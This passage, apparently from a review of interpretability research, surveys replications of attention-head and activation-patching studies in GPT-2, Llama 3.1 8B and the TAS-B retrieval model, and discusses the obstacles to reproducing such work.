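In percentage points, the boost has the smallest effect for "Fact Check" and "Review", at about 29 points each, and the largest for "Validate", at about 44. The last column, computed from their counts, shows how much the boost multiplies the odds of a true answer over a false one, and by this measure the effect is largest for "Review". Much of the apparent difference between opening words comes from their different starting points, just as the same change in logits can produce very different changes in probability. Campregher and colleagues tried nine other openings and found that the important heads in GPT-2 small always favoured the same answer, with limited changes in strength.

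### A newer model

The claim that a few specialised heads decide the outcome did not hold up well in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the same readout, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, 27.20, that strongly favours the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Disabling 27.20, or boosting the two heads that most favour the true answer by a factor of 5, had only a mild effect, with the share of true answers rising from 15% to 22%.

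They give two possible explanations: Llama may distribute this work over more heads, or the readout may fail to find the right ones. The readout did behave oddly in this model. It showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits appeared in the last layer alone. Patching each of the model's 1,024 heads would help distinguish the explanations, because it would also detect heads that act through later components.

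### Activation patching in a retrieval model

The only replication that uses activation patching is of a search model, not a text generator. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, repeated Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff's 2024 study of TAS-B, a small transformer with 6 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. TAS-B turns a query and a document into one vector each and uses the dot product of the two vectors as the document's relevance score.

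Chen and colleagues studied how the model detects that a document contains a query term. They appended the term to a document in one run and the filler word "a" in the other. They then patched activations from the run with the term into the run with the filler and measured how much of the difference in relevance this restored. This is denoising if the document with the extra term counts as the clean input.

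The main results held. Patching had its largest effects at occurrences of the query term and, in the last layer, at the CLS token, whose vector represents the whole document. Among the most relevant 10% of documents for each query, the same four attention heads stood out as in the original study: 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8.

Some details differed. In layer 4, for instance, the original study found similar effects at the added term and the CLS token, while the reproduction found a stronger effect at the added term. Savolainen and colleagues used the original dataset, so sampling can't explain the difference, and some setting probably differed.

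The role of the four heads looks more limited than the original study suggested. When Savolainen and colleagues put the query term at the start of the document, the heads' effects were close to zero, and three of the four ranked lowest of all. Chen and colleagues hadn't reported this condition for individual heads. Savolainen and colleagues also found less support for the original claim that the model stores information about query terms mainly near the start of the document.

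Savolainen and colleagues then tested the model on new data in Spanish and Chinese. The important token positions were much the same as in English, but no attention heads stood out. The researchers suggest that the model, which was trained on English text, may not have developed clear attention patterns for other languages.

They also tested whether the model encodes document length. Adding one irrelevant word didn't reliably lower the relevance score, so they doubled each document's length with copies of "guantanamo", a word that appeared in none of the queries or documents. Patching then had an effect only at the CLS token, and no attention head mattered as much as the original four.

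The formula for the normalised effect requires the edit to always change relevance in the expected direction, but in these experiments it did the opposite on some documents. The averages therefore mixed positive and negative scores that were difficult to interpret. Savolainen and colleagues reduced the problem by selecting the queries that responded most strongly, so their results describe documents on which the model behaves as expected.

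### The founding studies

Most of the later work described so far re-tested the studies by Vig, Meng and Wang and their colleagues with a changed method. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda's noise condition comes closest to a repeat, but it used different prompts and narrower windows. For IOI, Miller and colleagues re-scored the published circuit, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-measured its heads by noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also studied gender bias, but they compared two rankings of heads and did not try to recover the original effect sizes.

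None of these papers re-runs a founding study in full as published, though such a re-run may exist elsewhere. The papers can show that a result depends on a design choice, but they are less suited to finding errors in the original code or data.

### Obstacles to repeating a study

Experiments can be hard to repeat even when the code is public. Dotsinski and colleagues found that Ortu and colleagues' code, in the *comp mech* repository, was spread over several branches and that many scripts needed substantial changes, although the repository gives a single command for running the experiments. They added missing experiments from other branches and fixed errors that had caused results to differ from the paper. Campregher and colleagues note that the repository also lacked the results of the original runs, so new results could only be compared with the published figures.

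The most serious fault was in the data. Ortu and colleagues say they kept only prompts that the model completes correctly when no false statement precedes them. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. The main result still held after the data were corrected.

Missing details also hampered the retrieval study. Savolainen and colleagues reused the final dataset because the original paper didn't explain its construction in enough detail to rebuild it. For the Spanish and Chinese versions, they had to guess which edit Chen and colleagues used to select queries.

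Computing power was a smaller obstacle. Campregher and colleagues needed about 24 hours of GPU time in total, and Dotsinski and colleagues needed just under 100, including failed runs.

A lack of recognition may discourage more researchers from attempting replications. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, machine learning rewards novelty, and replications offer no new architecture, dataset or record score. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) exists to give replications a venue, and Dotsinski and colleagues published theirs through its 2025 edition. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, for papers that TMLR has already accepted.
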